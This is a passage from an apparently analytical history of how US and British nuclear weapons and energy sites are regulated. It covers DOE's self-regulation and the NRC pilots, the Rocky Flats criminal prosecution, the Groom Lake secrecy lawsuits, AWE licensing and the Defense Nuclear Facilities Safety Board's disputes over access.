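In August 1998, Moler wrote that DOE expected "clear benefits" from outside regulation. The next secretary, Bill Richardson, abandoned the idea in February 1999. He told Congress that the pilots had not shown many of the expected benefits, and that the costs and difficulties seemed to outweigh the benefits. The NRC concluded from the same pilots that it could regulate similar facilities with few changes.

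DOE estimated that the switch would cost between $7 million and $23 million at the three sites, if they needed only minor upgrades. The NRC thought this was much too high. The two agencies disagreed mainly over whether the NRC would waive rules that made little sense at an old government site. DOE included the cost of the Oak Ridge alarms even though NRC officials had said they would probably not require them.

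The $75 million for Berkeley's accelerators was especially misleading. Jones found that the laboratory had always planned to dismantle them, so most of the cost had nothing to do with the NRC. The figure also came from a 1992 report, and the laboratory had since told DOE that it expected to spend about half as much.

The agencies also disagreed about what would happen to DOE's own inspectors. If DOE kept them all, regulation by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would only add expense. At the NRC's *Briefing on Status of External Regulation of DOE Facilities* (1999), Commissioner Edward McGaffigan said that licensing DOE and leaving its system in place could produce "the worst of all worlds". He wanted to license the University of California, which ran the Berkeley laboratory, and treat the laboratory like any other large campus with radioactive materials. The NRC estimated that this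 would take one-fifth of one employee's time each year.

At the briefing, Jackson asked what the NRC would add if DOE was running the pilot facilities safely. Carl Paperiello, a senior NRC official, mentioned a well-defined process, openness and public confidence. DOE could reasonably object that none of these was a measured improvement in safety. But the pilots could hardly have measured one, because the agencies had chosen facilities already in good condition and the inspectors had no power to enforce changes.

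DOE had also changed its position before the agencies finished their reports. McGaffigan said the Berkeley report had been ready for most of a year, but the NRC could not get DOE to agree to it. The NRC eventually published its own report instead of a joint one.

The NRC had the better argument about the three pilot sites, and GAO's check of the figures supports it. DOE was right that the wider cost was uncertain, since an informal promise of waivers does not bind future inspectors. Beyond the pilot sites, the facilities that most needed outside regulation would also have been the most expensive to regulate. Commissioner Greta Dicus warned that many other DOE facilities were less safe than the NRC would like, and that bringing them under its rules would be very expensive.

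### The Board's argument against regulating weapons work

Congress asked the Board what its role should be if an outside agency regulated the weapons sites. The Board's 1998 report opposed the change, mainly because of delay. NRC licensing allowed public hearings and court appeals, and a recent application for a uranium enrichment plant had failed after several years of hearings. The Board thought opponents of nuclear weapons could use the same process to cripple the weapons programme. A regulator that refused a licence would also, in effect, overrule the president and Congress on national security.

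The Board's second objection was duplication. DOE already regulated its contractors, so the NRC would become "a regulator regulating the regulator regulating the contractors". The NRC had estimated that it would need 1,100 to 1,600 more staff to cover all of DOE. DOE estimated that the whole change, including its response to new rules, would cost between $3.9 billion and $7.4 billion over more than a decade. The Board argued that it had already improved safety at much lower cost by working with DOE's experts instead of confronting them in hearings.

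The Board had a stake in the outcome, because O'Leary's plan would have abolished it. Its evidence on delay was also limited. It relied partly on a 1997 court case in which the government had argued that even a modest delay to its weapons programme could harm national security. This was the operator's own view, and the case was not about an NRC licence.

Delay was still a risk, but Congress could have reduced it without leaving DOE to regulate itself. It could have allowed closed hearings on secret designs, set deadlines for decisions and let the president overrule the regulator in writing. US hazardous waste law already allowed the president to exempt a federal site. The Board compared its own work mainly with full commercial licensing, which made the choice seem more limited than it was.

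### GAO's replies

GAO acknowledged the Board's contribution to safety but pointed out that the Board was not a regulator, because it could not license plants or penalise anyone for breaking DOE's rules. In October 2001, Congress told DOE to prepare a plan for transferring regulation of ten non-defence science laboratories to the NRC and OSHA. Two months later, GAO recommended that DOE stop regulating itself.

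GAO's *Observations on Using External Agencies to Regulate Nuclear and Worker Safety* (2002) reported small estimated costs for these laboratories. The NRC expected to need 22 staff and $4.5 million a year once the system was running, and OSHA 19 staff and about $2.1 million. The directors of six laboratories, which had nearly 90% of the group's budget, supported the change if their contractors held the licences and DOE reduced its own oversight. Some thought they could then cut or reassign up to 30% of their safety and environmental staff.

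These savings were forecasts by people who disliked DOE's supervision, and GAO checked only whether they were reasonable. Fewer safety staff could also mean less safety. But Battelle, which managed three of the laboratories, spent a much smaller share of its costs on safety and environmental work at its private laboratories than at DOE's. It concluded that differences in the hazards could not explain the gap.

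GAO's best answer to the security argument was that Britain and France both used outside regulators for parts of their nuclear weapons research. Britain moved much of the oversight of two weapons research sites to external regulators within two years of handing the sites to contractors. British officials told GAO that safety had improved and workers felt freer to raise concerns. These examples show that outside regulation of weapons research is possible, although officials describing their own reform are not the most reliable source on how well it worked.

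DOE's plan arrived in July 2002, a month late. It showed that within two years all ten laboratories could move to OSHA regulation and eight of them to NRC regulation. But DOE proposed to study the costs and benefits at two laboratories before deciding whether to go ahead. Jones (2002), in *Observations on Externally Regulating Nuclear and Worker Safety in DOE's Science Laboratories*, told Congress that the question was now how to make the change, not whether to make it, but Congress did not make the change.

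### Fining contractors instead

DOE already had a partial substitute for an outside regulator. The Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988 allowed DOE to fine contractors for breaking its nuclear safety rules, initially up to $100,000 a day for each violation. In December 2002, Congress told DOE to write enforceable worker safety rules as well, with fines of up to $70,000 a day, and DOE issued them in 2006. For a breach of the worker safety rules, DOE can fine the contractor or reduce the contractor's fee, but not both.

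The 1988 Act exempted seven contractors from the nuclear safety fines, including the University of California, which ran the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories. Congress ended the exemption in 2005, but capped a non-profit contractor's total yearly fines at the fee it earned.

These fines give contractors a financial reason to follow the rules, and DOE's enforcement staff may understand the work better than an outsider would. But the department still writes the rules, decides whether to investigate, and depends on the same contractors to meet its production targets. The fines improve control over contractors but give no one control over DOE, which cannot fine itself if an accident happens because it refused to pay for a repair.

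### Reactors that DOE approves without an NRC licence

The NRC normally licenses commercial reactors, but the Atomic Energy Act lets DOE authorise some reactors for research and demonstration. Orrick's *Proposed NRC Rule Leverages DOE and DOW Authorizations for More Efficient Licensing* (2026) explains that such a reactor must be under contract with DOE and "for the account of" the department, and cannot be part of a commercial electricity system. DOE had mostly used this power for a few reactors on government land.

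In May 2025, President Trump ordered DOE to approve at least three experimental reactors, with the goal of each reaching *criticality*, a sustained nuclear reaction, by 4 July 2026. DOE chose 11 projects by ten companies, including some projects outside its own sites. Four reactors reached criticality by the deadline, according to the Department of Energy (2026). A fifth, which the company Oklo built in Texas, followed in August, and DOE cleared it for unrestricted operation in November, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026).

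The programme has speeded up construction. It is too early to judge its effect on safety, particularly because at least one of the four reactors met the deadline with a "zero-power" test, which produces almost no heat.

DOE also rewrote its safety *orders*, the internal directives that supplement federal regulations. It must publish changes to regulations and invite comments, but it can change orders without consulting the public. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) found that DOE had shared the new orders with the companies but not the public. NPR obtained more than a dozen of them and compared them with the old versions:

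- DOE had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. Seven security directives of over 500 pages became one order of 23 pages.
- It had removed the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even when they were already below the legal limit.
- Operators no longer had to assign an engineer to each critical safety system.
- A worker could receive more radiation before DOE had to open an accident investigation.
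- Discharging radioactive material into public sewers, which the old order had prohibited with some exceptions, was now something that operators "should" avoid.

DOE said it had removed unnecessary burdens without reducing safety. Some of the old rules may have been excessive. Kathryn Huff, a former head of DOE's nuclear energy office, told NPR that it was worth reconsidering the dose rule, which some operators had applied too strictly, but she objected to the secrecy and the weaker environmental rules. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman, said shorter orders could make it less clear how to comply. According to NPR (2026), DOE published the orders after NPR's report and told NPR so in response to a freedom of information request.

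The worker safety rules were harder to change quietly because they are regulations, so DOE had to publish its proposal to amend them, which it did in January 2026 (Nuclear News, *DOE looks to streamline worker safety and health regs*, 2026). According to NPR, the changes would remove some standards for welding and respiratory protection. DOE could then no longer fine contractors for breaching those standards.

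The reviewers are under pressure too. About 30 DOE experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC check the designs. Each company has a "Concierge Team" whose members work to speed up its application and report directly to the Energy Secretary. DOE says the team has no authority over the reviewers. But the secretary is responsible for both the deadline and the safety decision, which is the conflict the 1995 committee wanted to remove.

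A company will still need an NRC licence to sell power commercially. In October 2026, the NRC made it easier for applicants to use data and analyses from DOE's programme, but promised to evaluate safety independently. The value of that promise depends on whether NRC staff have the time and data to repeat DOE's most important calculations.

### What a planned transfer needs

A transfer should begin with a statute that sets dates for each group of sites. O'Leary's detailed timetable was not written into law, so her successors could abandon it without asking Congress. A statute could still start with the simpler laboratories, as O'Leary's timetable would have, provided that it also fixed a date for the weapons plants, because otherwise the operator may hand over its safest sites and keep the rest.

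The law must also name the licence holder. Dicus (1999) argued in *External Regulation of DOE Facilities* that the NRC could regulate DOE, its contractor or both, depending on the site. In most cases the contractor should hold the licence for daily operations, and DOE should have a separate legal duty to fund repairs that the regulator requires. DOE should then stop the inspections that the regulator takes over, but it will still need enough experts to supervise its contractor.

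The regulator needs money and staff before it takes on new work. When Congress considered the pilots' results in 1999, the NRC's staffing was at its lowest level in 20 years, and Dicus warned that regulating DOE without new funds would take attention away from civil nuclear plants. She wanted Congress to fund the work directly and recover the cost through fees. The fees should be compulsory, so that the operator cannot weaken an inspection by refusing to pay for it.

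Old buildings need their own rules because a plant from the 1950s may never meet a modern standard. The regulator could publish a list of temporary exemptions, each with a reason, an expiry date and any extra precautions. This would have settled much of the argument over costs at Berkeley and Oak Ridge. It would also stop the operator from treating an informal waiver as permanent.

Pilots can help work out these details, but they should include at least one difficult site and give inspectors the power to stop dangerous work. The agencies should agree beforehand on what to measure, such as how quickly managers fix serious hazards, and compare the results with similar sites that DOE still regulates. Someone other than the operator or the future regulator should check the costs, since both have a stake in the result.

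Managers also have to get used to a regulator they cannot overrule. Reynolds and his colleagues, who advised nuclear companies, warned that DOE would have to treat NRC requirements as binding, admit problems publicly and apply lessons from one site to all the others. The department could practise this before the law took effect by publishing its own inspection reports and making a named official responsible for each unresolved hazard.

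## Enforcing criminal law against a government site: Rocky Flats

In 1989 the Department of Energy (DOE) still regulated nuclear safety at its own weapons plants. That June, federal agents raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, and the Justice Department later prosecuted the company that ran it. This was the first prosecution for environmental crimes at a DOE plant.

### A plant with little outside inspection

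Rocky Flats, 16 miles north-west of Denver, made the plutonium "triggers" that set off nuclear weapons. About 6,000 people worked there. The government owned the site, but Dow Chemical ran it until 1975, when Rockwell International took over. According to the Department of Energy's *Rocky Flats History*, the contracts covered the companies' costs, paid a profit based on subjective performance ratings, and protected them from most financial risks.

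DOE supervised Rockwell from an office at the plant. Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992), a leaked report attributed to the jurors who later investigated the plant, says that in 1985 only two of the office's roughly 55 staff dealt with environmental and safety issues, both part-time. The judge said his court had never received this version of the report, so its details are best treated as allegations. The jurors also alleged that DOE left environmental compliance out of the criteria for Rockwell's bonuses, which were worth millions of dollars. They said DOE had refused almost every request from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and Colorado's health department to inspect the plant, citing national security or a lack of jurisdiction.

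Hassler (1994), a lawyer who had worked on the case for the Justice Department, writes in *Congressional Oversight of Federal Environmental Prosecutions* that environmental regulators had taken no significant civil action against the plant before the raid. Rockwell had reportedly paid EPA $47,500 in 1987 for mishandling transformers that contained toxic chemicals.

### From the state's files to the raid

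The FBI began investigating in 1987. The jurors wrote that much of the FBI's evidence came from documents that DOE and Rockwell had themselves filed with Colorado's health department, including an application for a hazardous waste permit. The state had not acted on those documents.

In October 1988 Mike Norton, the US attorney (the chief federal prosecutor) for Colorado, allowed agents to watch the plant from the air, the Denver columnist Calhoun reported. The agents were interested in Building 771's incinerator, which was supposed to recover plutonium. The building was closed that autumn because of safety problems. Infrared images convinced the FBI that somebody had run the incinerator at night on 9, 10 and 15 December, according to the Deseret News' *FBI Spies Report Illegal Burning and Dumping at Rocky Flats*.

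Jon Lipsky, the lead FBI agent, described this evidence in a 116-page *affidavit*, a sworn statement used to obtain a search warrant. The Los Angeles Times' *Aerial Photos Spotted Peril at A-Plant, Affidavit Shows* reported that the affidavit also accused the plant's operators of discharging pollutants into a creek and dumping hazardous waste without a permit.

On 6 June 1989, about 75 FBI and EPA agents entered the Rocky Flats plant, whose managers had been expecting a briefing on environmental terrorists. The agents took 135 boxes of records from the plant and 49 from DOE's regional office in Albuquerque, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant*.

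### Which allegations held up

The most dramatic allegation was "midnight burning", the claim that the Building 771 incinerator had been run in breach of the shutdown. After years of investigation, the prosecutors concluded that this had not happened. Lipsky disagreed, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining why in public. Hassler interviewed the other leading members of the team, including the lead prosecutor in Denver and the lead EPA agent, and none of them agreed with him. According to *Suspicions Confirmed*, on a former plant insider's personal website, Rocky Flats Facts, an expert told the Justice Department that the heat probably came from the building's heating system.

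Many of the less dramatic allegations were true. Rockwell had stored *pondcrete*, a mixture of concrete and waste sludge, outdoors in thousands of blocks, some of which were soft and leaking. One worker testified that his foreman had told him to cover soft blocks with fresh concrete to fool inspectors. In February 1989 chromic acid leaked into the plant's sewage system. Rockwell sprayed the contaminated water over frozen fields, and it ran off into nearby creeks.

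| Allegation | Result |
|---|---|
| Illegal storage of pondcrete and other waste | Guilty plea |
| Illegal discharges, the chromic acid spill and spraying | Guilty plea |
| Secret burning during the shutdown | Prosecutors concluded that it had not happened |
| Earlier burning of hazardous waste without a permit | True, but no charge because DOE had approved it |
| False statements to regulators | No charge against any individual |
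| Breaches of worker safety rules | No charge, because DOE was exempt from the national rules and had not properly set its own |

Prosecutors said none of the crimes Rockwell admitted had put anyone outside the plant in imminent danger. But they noted in their sentencing memo that they had not broadly surveyed public health.

### The grand jury's revolt

A federal *grand jury* is a group of citizens who hear the prosecution's evidence in secret and decide whether it justifies criminal charges. The 23 jurors in this case started work in August 1989. They heard more than 100 witnesses over two and a half years, according to the appeal judge Hartz (2006) in *In re Special Grand Jury 89-2*.

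The Los Angeles Times' *Showdown at Rocky Flats* reported that by August 1991 the jurors wanted to charge five Rockwell managers, three DOE managers, Rockwell itself, and EG&G, which had replaced Rockwell at the plant. They also wanted to publish a report calling for the plant's permanent closure. They did not know that prosecutors had been negotiating a settlement with Rockwell for nine months.

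In November Norton told the jurors that he would not sign the *indictments*, or formal charges, they wanted. Justice Department officials in Washington had also decided that the law allowed grand jury reports only on organised crime. Ken Fimberg, the lead prosecutor in Denver, had argued for a report and warned his superiors that the jurors would write one anyway. They wrote it without the prosecutors' help and submitted it with their own draft indictments on 24 March 1992.

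Two days later, Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanours under the hazardous waste law and the Clean Water Act. It agreed to pay $18.5 million, including $2 million to Colorado. Prosecutors charged no individuals.

The jurors could not override this decision. Finesilver (1993), the judge supervising the grand jury, ruled in *In Re Grand Jury Proceedings* that their indictments had no legal force without the US attorney's signature. He also refused to publish their full report, because it accused identifiable people and lacked enough evidence for its conclusions. He released an edited version in January 1993. By then somebody had leaked an earlier draft to the press, and the Justice Department was investigating the jurors for breaking their oath of secrecy.

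### Why it was hard to charge anyone but Rockwell

The jurors accepted that they could not indict a federal agency, so their report named DOE as an "unindicted co-conspirator". DOE officials, however, could be indicted. In 1989 a jury had convicted three civilian Army managers of hazardous waste crimes at the Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, and an appeals court rejected their claim of sovereign immunity the following year. But to convict an individual, a prosecutor has to prove what that person did and knew.

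Some government employees told the grand jury that they had not personally directed the waste operations, that poor management was not a crime, or that they had relied on bad legal advice. The jurors rejected all these defences. They were right that ignorance of the law is generally no excuse, but a trial jury might have hesitated to convict a manager who had followed the department's lawyers' advice on an unsettled question.

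DOE had helped keep the question unsettled. After losing the Y-12 case in 1984, it argued that the hazardous waste law did not cover waste that was also radioactive. It gave up most of that argument by 1987, but then claimed that thousands of drums at Rocky Flats held "residues" instead of waste, because somebody might one day recover plutonium from them. A federal court rejected that claim in 1990, after the raid.

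DOE's approval also protected the people who had run the Building 771 incinerator. The sentencing memo confirmed that the incinerator had burned hazardous waste and recovered no plutonium since at least 1980. But the prosecutors brought no charge, because DOE had "endorsed and directed" the practice "at a broad institutional level". This was fair to the workers, but it makes a breach harder to punish when more senior officials approve it.

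In September 1989 Rockwell sued the government, claiming that its contract required it to break the hazardous waste law (Los Angeles Times, *Rockwell Sues U.S. Over Contract*, 1989). The company had a point, since there was no legal way to treat, store or dispose of some of the plant's mixed waste. DOE could have asked the president for an exemption, but the jurors found that it never had.

Water law left another gap. A prosecutor told the jurors that, under a Supreme Court ruling, the Clean Water Act did not stop DOE or its contractors from releasing radioactive material into rivers and reservoirs. The jurors had heard testimony about such releases but left them out of their report. The Los Angeles Times' *Grand Jury's Accusations in A-Plant Case Released* reports that the government went further in its published reply to the jurors, arguing that nobody could enforce the Act against a federal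 facility regulated under the Atomic Energy Act. That argument is hard to reconcile with Rockwell's guilty plea, which included Clean Water Act violations.

### Who paid

DOE's contracts included *indemnities*, promises to cover a contractor's losses. The prosecutors said Rocky Flats was the first case in which a DOE contractor, not the taxpayer, had paid the fine. The fine was four times the previous record for hazardous waste. However, the Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant* reports a House subcommittee's finding that it was $4 million less than Rockwell had earned from the plant between 1987 and 1989, when the crimes took place.

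In 2003 a federal appeals court held that Rockwell could recover from DOE the cost of successfully defending itself against environmental criminal charges (*Abraham v. Rockwell Int'l Corp*, Environmental Law Reporter, 2003). Compensating a company for failed charges is reasonable, but it means the government pays for both the prosecution and the defence. Disputes over other legal bills lasted much longer. Only in 2014 did DOE agree to pay $4.5 million to Boeing, which had bought much of Rockwell's defence business (Nartker, *DOE Agrees to Pay Boeing $4.5 Million in Rocky Flats Legal Fees*, 2014).

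DOE also used taxpayers' money to defend its contractors against lawsuits from members of the public. Between October 1990 and May 1993 it spent $47 million on private lawyers to fight class actions over pollution from its plants, including $7 million for Rocky Flats (High Country News' *Public foots DOE bill*).

### Did the settlement protect guilty officials?

The jurors thought so, and the House subcommittee largely agreed. Its chairman, Howard Wolpe, objected to the prosecutors' explanation that DOE's culture was to blame. He told Fimberg that a culture is only a set of individuals acting on certain values, and that the purpose of law is to change behaviour. No one is accountable if officials can blame their agency's culture and nobody can charge the agency.

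The subcommittee's lawyer, Edith Holleman, thought the prosecutors had wasted time looking for secret dumping when they could have charged people with lying. For example, DOE and Rockwell had claimed that the incinerator was recovering plutonium. The jurors also alleged that DOE's plant manager had signed a long permit application without reading it, after less than a week in the job. By charging people with making false statements, the prosecutors would have avoided much of the argument about whether the waste law applied.

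The prosecutors replied that they had charged the most serious crimes they could readily prove. Few plant workers had cooperated. Fimberg had expected to find rogue individuals burying waste, but found an institution whose habits neither Congress nor the regulators had challenged. "How do you indict a culture?" he asked. He also thought the jurors failed to distinguish bad conduct from criminal conduct. One juror later conceded that this "was not a particularly strong criminal case".

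Hassler found a serious error in the subcommittee's claim that Washington had pushed for a lower fine. The subcommittee had mistaken a Denver prosecutor for a Washington one. The two Denver lawyers disagreed most. One aimed for $21 million to $28 million and the other for $1 million, while the two from Washington wanted $4 million and $6 million. Hassler was defending former colleagues, but the figures come from the subcommittee's own report.

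A 1994 Justice Department review called the settlement "an appropriate exercise of prosecutorial discretion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Replies to Criticism of Its Role in Rocky Flats*. However, Calhoun's *Justice (Dept.) Is Served* points out that the reviewers relied largely on the prosecutors' own view of the evidence and did not contact the jurors' lawyer. The reviewers also acknowledged that Washington had overruled the prosecutors on the grand jury report.

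The prosecutors were probably right that waste charges against individual managers would have been hard to prove. They are less convincing about false-statement charges. Fimberg thought there might have been some basis for these, and admitted that without the settlement his team "would have wrestled further" over charging individuals. This suggests that the settlement gave up more than Norton acknowledged, though it doesn't show that any particular official was guilty. There is much stronger evidence that Washington interfered with the jurors' report than with the charges or the fine.

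### Closure and clean-up

DOE suspended nuclear work at Rocky Flats in 1989, and EG&G took over from Rockwell on 1 January 1990. Production of weapons parts never resumed, probably in large part because the government needed fewer new weapons after the Cold War ended.

The plant was still breaking the law after EG&G replaced Rockwell as contractor. In June 1992, three months after Rockwell's plea, Colorado's health department cited EG&G for 56 hazardous waste violations. The sudden shutdown had also created new risks by leaving large amounts of plutonium in various stages of processing.

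DOE first estimated that the clean-up would take 65 years and cost more than $36 billion. A new contractor, Kaiser-Hill, started work in 1995 under a contract that tied 85% of its fee to measurable results, and a second contract in 2000 rewarded it for finishing safely and early. Under EPA's *Rocky Flats Cleanup Agreement*, EPA and Colorado had the power to approve and monitor the work. GAO's *Nuclear Cleanup of Rocky Flats* (2006) reported that Kaiser-Hill declared the clean-up complete in October 2005, at a cost of about $7 billion.

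Lipsky left the FBI to campaign against plans to turn much of the site into a wildlife refuge. He argued that the site was still unsafe, which DOE denied. Several local groups later asked a court to release the grand jury's records, hoping for evidence of remaining contamination. The prosecution had collected a lot of information about the site, but secrecy rules kept most of it from nearby residents.

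### Using criminal law against a state operator

Criminal investigators have powers that are especially useful against a secretive operator. EPA had spent years asking to inspect Rocky Flats, while the FBI, with a warrant, got into both the plant and DOE's regional office in a day. A grand jury can also compel witnesses to testify. But these powers help only if a prosecutor is willing to investigate another part of the same government. Fimberg told Congress that two of DOE's 16 other sites were worse than Rocky Flats, and that no prosecutor had pursued a case against either.

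Even a willing prosecutor can punish only crimes that can be proved, and a conviction does not provide a site with waste storage. Convictions also come late. Rockwell pleaded guilty about five years after the FBI started investigating. The Federal Facility Compliance Act, which Congress passed later in 1992, was better suited to routine violations because it let regulators fine the agency itself without proving a crime.

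A government can make it easier to hold its officials accountable by requiring a named person to approve in writing any departure from safety or environmental law. If the approval is dishonest, prosecutors know whom to investigate, while junior staff who relied on it in good faith have a defence. Contracts should also specify which fines and legal costs the contractor must pay itself.

Failures of a whole organisation need a public inquiry with its own power to obtain documents. At Rocky Flats, the jurors tried to investigate such failures themselves, without legal help and under an oath of secrecy. An inquiry could have examined why DOE had so few environmental staff and why it awarded bonuses without regard to legal compliance, and published the answers without having to prove that anyone had committed a crime.

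## Inspecting secret programmes

The Rocky Flats jurors alleged that the Department of Energy (DOE) had used national security as an excuse to keep environmental inspectors out. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a drawing of a warhead part could help another country build one, and even a list of waste chemicals may reveal what a factory makes. A government can exempt secret work from the law, leave it to an in-house regulator, give outside inspectors security clearance, or let inspectors see everything and publish only part of what they find. Many governments combine these options.

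### Exempting a site: the Groom Lake lawsuits

An exemption protects secrets well and places no burden on the operator, but it does not reduce the hazard. In the 1990s, former workers at a secret US Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, popularly known as Area 51, claimed that open burning of hazardous waste had poisoned them. The press freedom group RCFP described their case in *High court won't review "state secrets" privilege in 'Area 51' case* (1998).

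The workers brought two citizen suits under the hazardous waste law. Helen Frost, a worker's widow, and others sued the Air Force over how it had handled the waste. Stella Kasza and others sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to inspect the base and publish the results.

The Air Force responded to Frost by invoking the *state secrets privilege*, which allows the government to withhold military secrets from a court case. The head of the department must claim it personally, and a judge must find that disclosure would create a reasonable danger to national security. The privilege is then absolute, however badly the other side needs the evidence. The Air Force secretary, Sheila Widnall, claimed it for ten categories of information, including budgets, staff and "security sensitive environmental data". She relied partly on the *mosaic theory*, the idea that an enemy can combine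 harmless facts to discover a secret.

The Air Force would not confirm that the base had any hazardous waste. All of Frost's claims depended on showing that it did, so the trial court ruled against her. In *Kasza v. Browner*, the appeal judge Rymer (1998) upheld the decision after reading the classified evidence in private, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The courts never determined whether the workers were right about the burning.

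Kasza's suit achieved more. EPA inspected the base between December 1994 and March 1995, after the workers sued, and gave its report to Nevada officials with the necessary security clearance. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lawsuits Allege Environmental Crimes at Secret Air Base* reported that the agreements behind the inspection allowed the first environmental inspections there. The trial judge then ruled that the waste law made no exception for classified information, so EPA had to publish its report unless the president exempted the base. President Clinton granted the exemption on 29 September 1995.

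### The test for an exemption

The president can exempt a federal site from a requirement of the waste law if doing so is in "the paramount interest of the United States". Lack of money justifies an exemption only if the president has asked Congress for the funds and Congress has refused. An exemption lasts at most a year, but the president can renew it and must report all exemptions to Congress each January.

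Clinton's exemption for Groom Lake covered only rules that would have required the disclosure of classified information. All other legal duties at the base remained in force, according to the Federal Register (1995). President Carter had gone much further in 1980, when he completely exempted another base, Fort Allen, from the waste law and other environmental laws. Clinton renewed the Groom Lake exemption in 1996. George W. Bush renewed it in September 2002, according to his *Message to the Congress on the United States Air Force Operating Location* (2003), and again a year later.

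Annual renewal makes one person accountable for the secrecy each year, but it can easily become a formality. The test is vague, and another judge on the appeal, Wallace Tashima, doubted that a court could ever overrule the president on it. Tashima objected more strongly to the court's view that the privilege and the exemption can exist side by side. A department head can use the privilege to withhold the same information without renewing the decision or telling Congress. The majority replied that the privilege applies only to evidence in court, while an exemption changes what a site has to do. This is correct, but Tashima was right to worry about accountability, because citizen suits are one of the few ways to enforce the waste law against a federal agency.

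The Groom Lake exemption is still a better model than Fort Allen's because it kept the results secret but let the inspections continue. EPA inspectors entered one of the most secret bases in the country, which weakens the argument that a site can be too sensitive to inspect.

### Keeping the inspectors in-house

An in-house regulator avoids many of these disputes because its staff already have clearance, and allies may be more willing to share designs with a ministry than with a civil agency. But the same minister can control the hazard, the regulator and the release of its findings, as happened with the fuel fault at Vulcan. If the inspectors and the operator share a mistaken assumption, nobody else can notice it. The separate defence unit proposed for Britain's merged nuclear regulator would also keep the ministry's secrecy rules.

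### Clearing outside inspectors: the Atomic Weapons Establishment

Britain has tested the claim that outsiders cannot regulate nuclear weapons work. The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board made a milder version of that claim in 1998, when it warned that licensing could cripple the American programme. The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs, builds, maintains and dismantles Britain's nuclear warheads, mainly at Aldermaston and Burghfield in Berkshire. Both sites were outside the civil licensing system until 1997, when they received licences from the nuclear inspectorate that later became part of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

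Licensing works at the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) much as it does at a civil nuclear site, and Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) inspectors with security clearance can visit the buildings and stop the work. In 2018 a court fined the company that then ran AWE £1 million after ONR prosecuted it over an electrical accident that endangered a worker. The Ministry of Defence took ownership of AWE in 2021, and the sites kept their licences.

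The MoD's own regulators, rather than ONR, oversee the warhead's design, its transport by road and site security. An ONR inspector can therefore ask whether a building would survive an earthquake or whether staff can assemble a warhead safely, but cannot require the warhead to have a safer design.

This boundary is awkward because the risk of assembling a weapon depends partly on its design, for example on how easily its explosives could go off if dropped. An inspector may need to know about the design without having authority over it. US law excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the Board's functions, but gives the Board access to any weapons information it needs for its other work.

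Britain has kept its nuclear deterrent in service during almost three decades of licensing, so outsiders can regulate weapons factories. This does not prove that licensing made AWE safer, or that an outsider could regulate warhead design equally well.

### Order 140.1 and the need to know

Inspectors with clearance still depend on the operator for documents. In May 2018, DOE issued Order 140.1, which changed how its staff and contractors dealt with the Board. DOE's deputy secretary said the previous manual had blurred the department's responsibilities with those of its outside advisers. According to the Exchange Monitor, the order put some facilities off-limits to the Board's inspectors and stopped the Board's safety recommendations from covering DOE's employees and contractors. DOE staff could talk to the Board only after headquarters had told them what to say.

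The Board held two public hearings on the order and complained to the energy secretary, who replied that the order did not hinder the Board's work. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020), however, found that the order restricted access in ways the law did not and departed from long-standing practice on meetings at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons.

Congress had already responded by changing the law in December 2019. The U.S. Code (2017) required DOE to give the Board "ready access" to whatever the Board considered necessary. DOE now has to give "prompt and unfettered access". The energy secretary can refuse access only to a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need the information for their duties. Congress also clarified that the Board's job includes protecting workers, and that the Board can see DOE's internal deliberations as long as it does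 not publish them. The Board has to report any refusals to Congress every six months.

DOE replaced the order in June 2020. GAO warned that the department might still interpret the rule on who needs information too broadly, and recommended a written agreement. The two agencies signed one in February 2022.

The agreement seemed to work for a while. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) reported no refusals in the first half of 2025, but DOE explicitly refused eight requests in the first half of 2026. In its July report to Congress, the Board (2026) called its problems with access the most significant in its history. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site* that the Board could no longer get unredacted reports, schedules of very hazardous work or access to databases at the Nevada site, where DOE carries out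 nuclear weapons experiments.

Several of the refusals followed a March 2026 memo from two senior DOE officials to field offices, which the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board later published. The officials told staff not to give the Board drafts of safety standards, and to send headquarters any request that might exceed the Board's authority. The next day, DOE paused its support for a review of electrical testers at Pantex. Workers use the testers on nuclear explosives, where a stray current could be very dangerous. DOE said it needed to consider whether the review was within the Board's jurisdiction.

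The Board seems to have a stronger legal case than the Department of Energy (DOE), because the law lets the Board decide what it needs and Congress had already rejected the argument about drafts. DOE does have some reasonable arguments. The Board is only an adviser, and many buildings at weapons sites have nothing to do with nuclear material. DOE also reported giving the Board more than 3,000 documents in the 2025 financial year, in response to 181 requests, though most of the refusals came later. The Board cannot compel DOE to comply, and by 10 July it had received no answer from the energy secretary to its April letter of complaint.

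DOE can also keep the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board out by not replying to its requests. The Board's staff spent five months trying to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory in Nevada. During that time, DOE's weapons agency conditionally approved an exemption from fire safety requirements, although its own expert analysis had found that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The Board's January 2026 report to Congress did not count any of this as a formal refusal. The Board now lists long-overdue requests as "constructive denials".

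### Publishing part of the truth

Inspectors can write a full report for people with clearance and a shorter one for everyone else. The public then learns roughly how well the operator is controlling the hazard, and ministers find it harder to ignore bad news. This works only if someone stops the operator from cutting too much from the public version. After the Windscale fire, readers of Macmillan's White Paper could not check it against the report he had withheld.

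The MoD released annual reports by its Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator (DNSR) between 2005 and 2015. It also released some reports on nuclear weapons safety with sensitive passages removed. When somebody challenged those cuts, Britain's information regulator, the ICO, found in *Ministry of Defence* (2010) that most of the missing text should stay secret. The MoD could evidently publish part of its safety findings without disclosing the rest.

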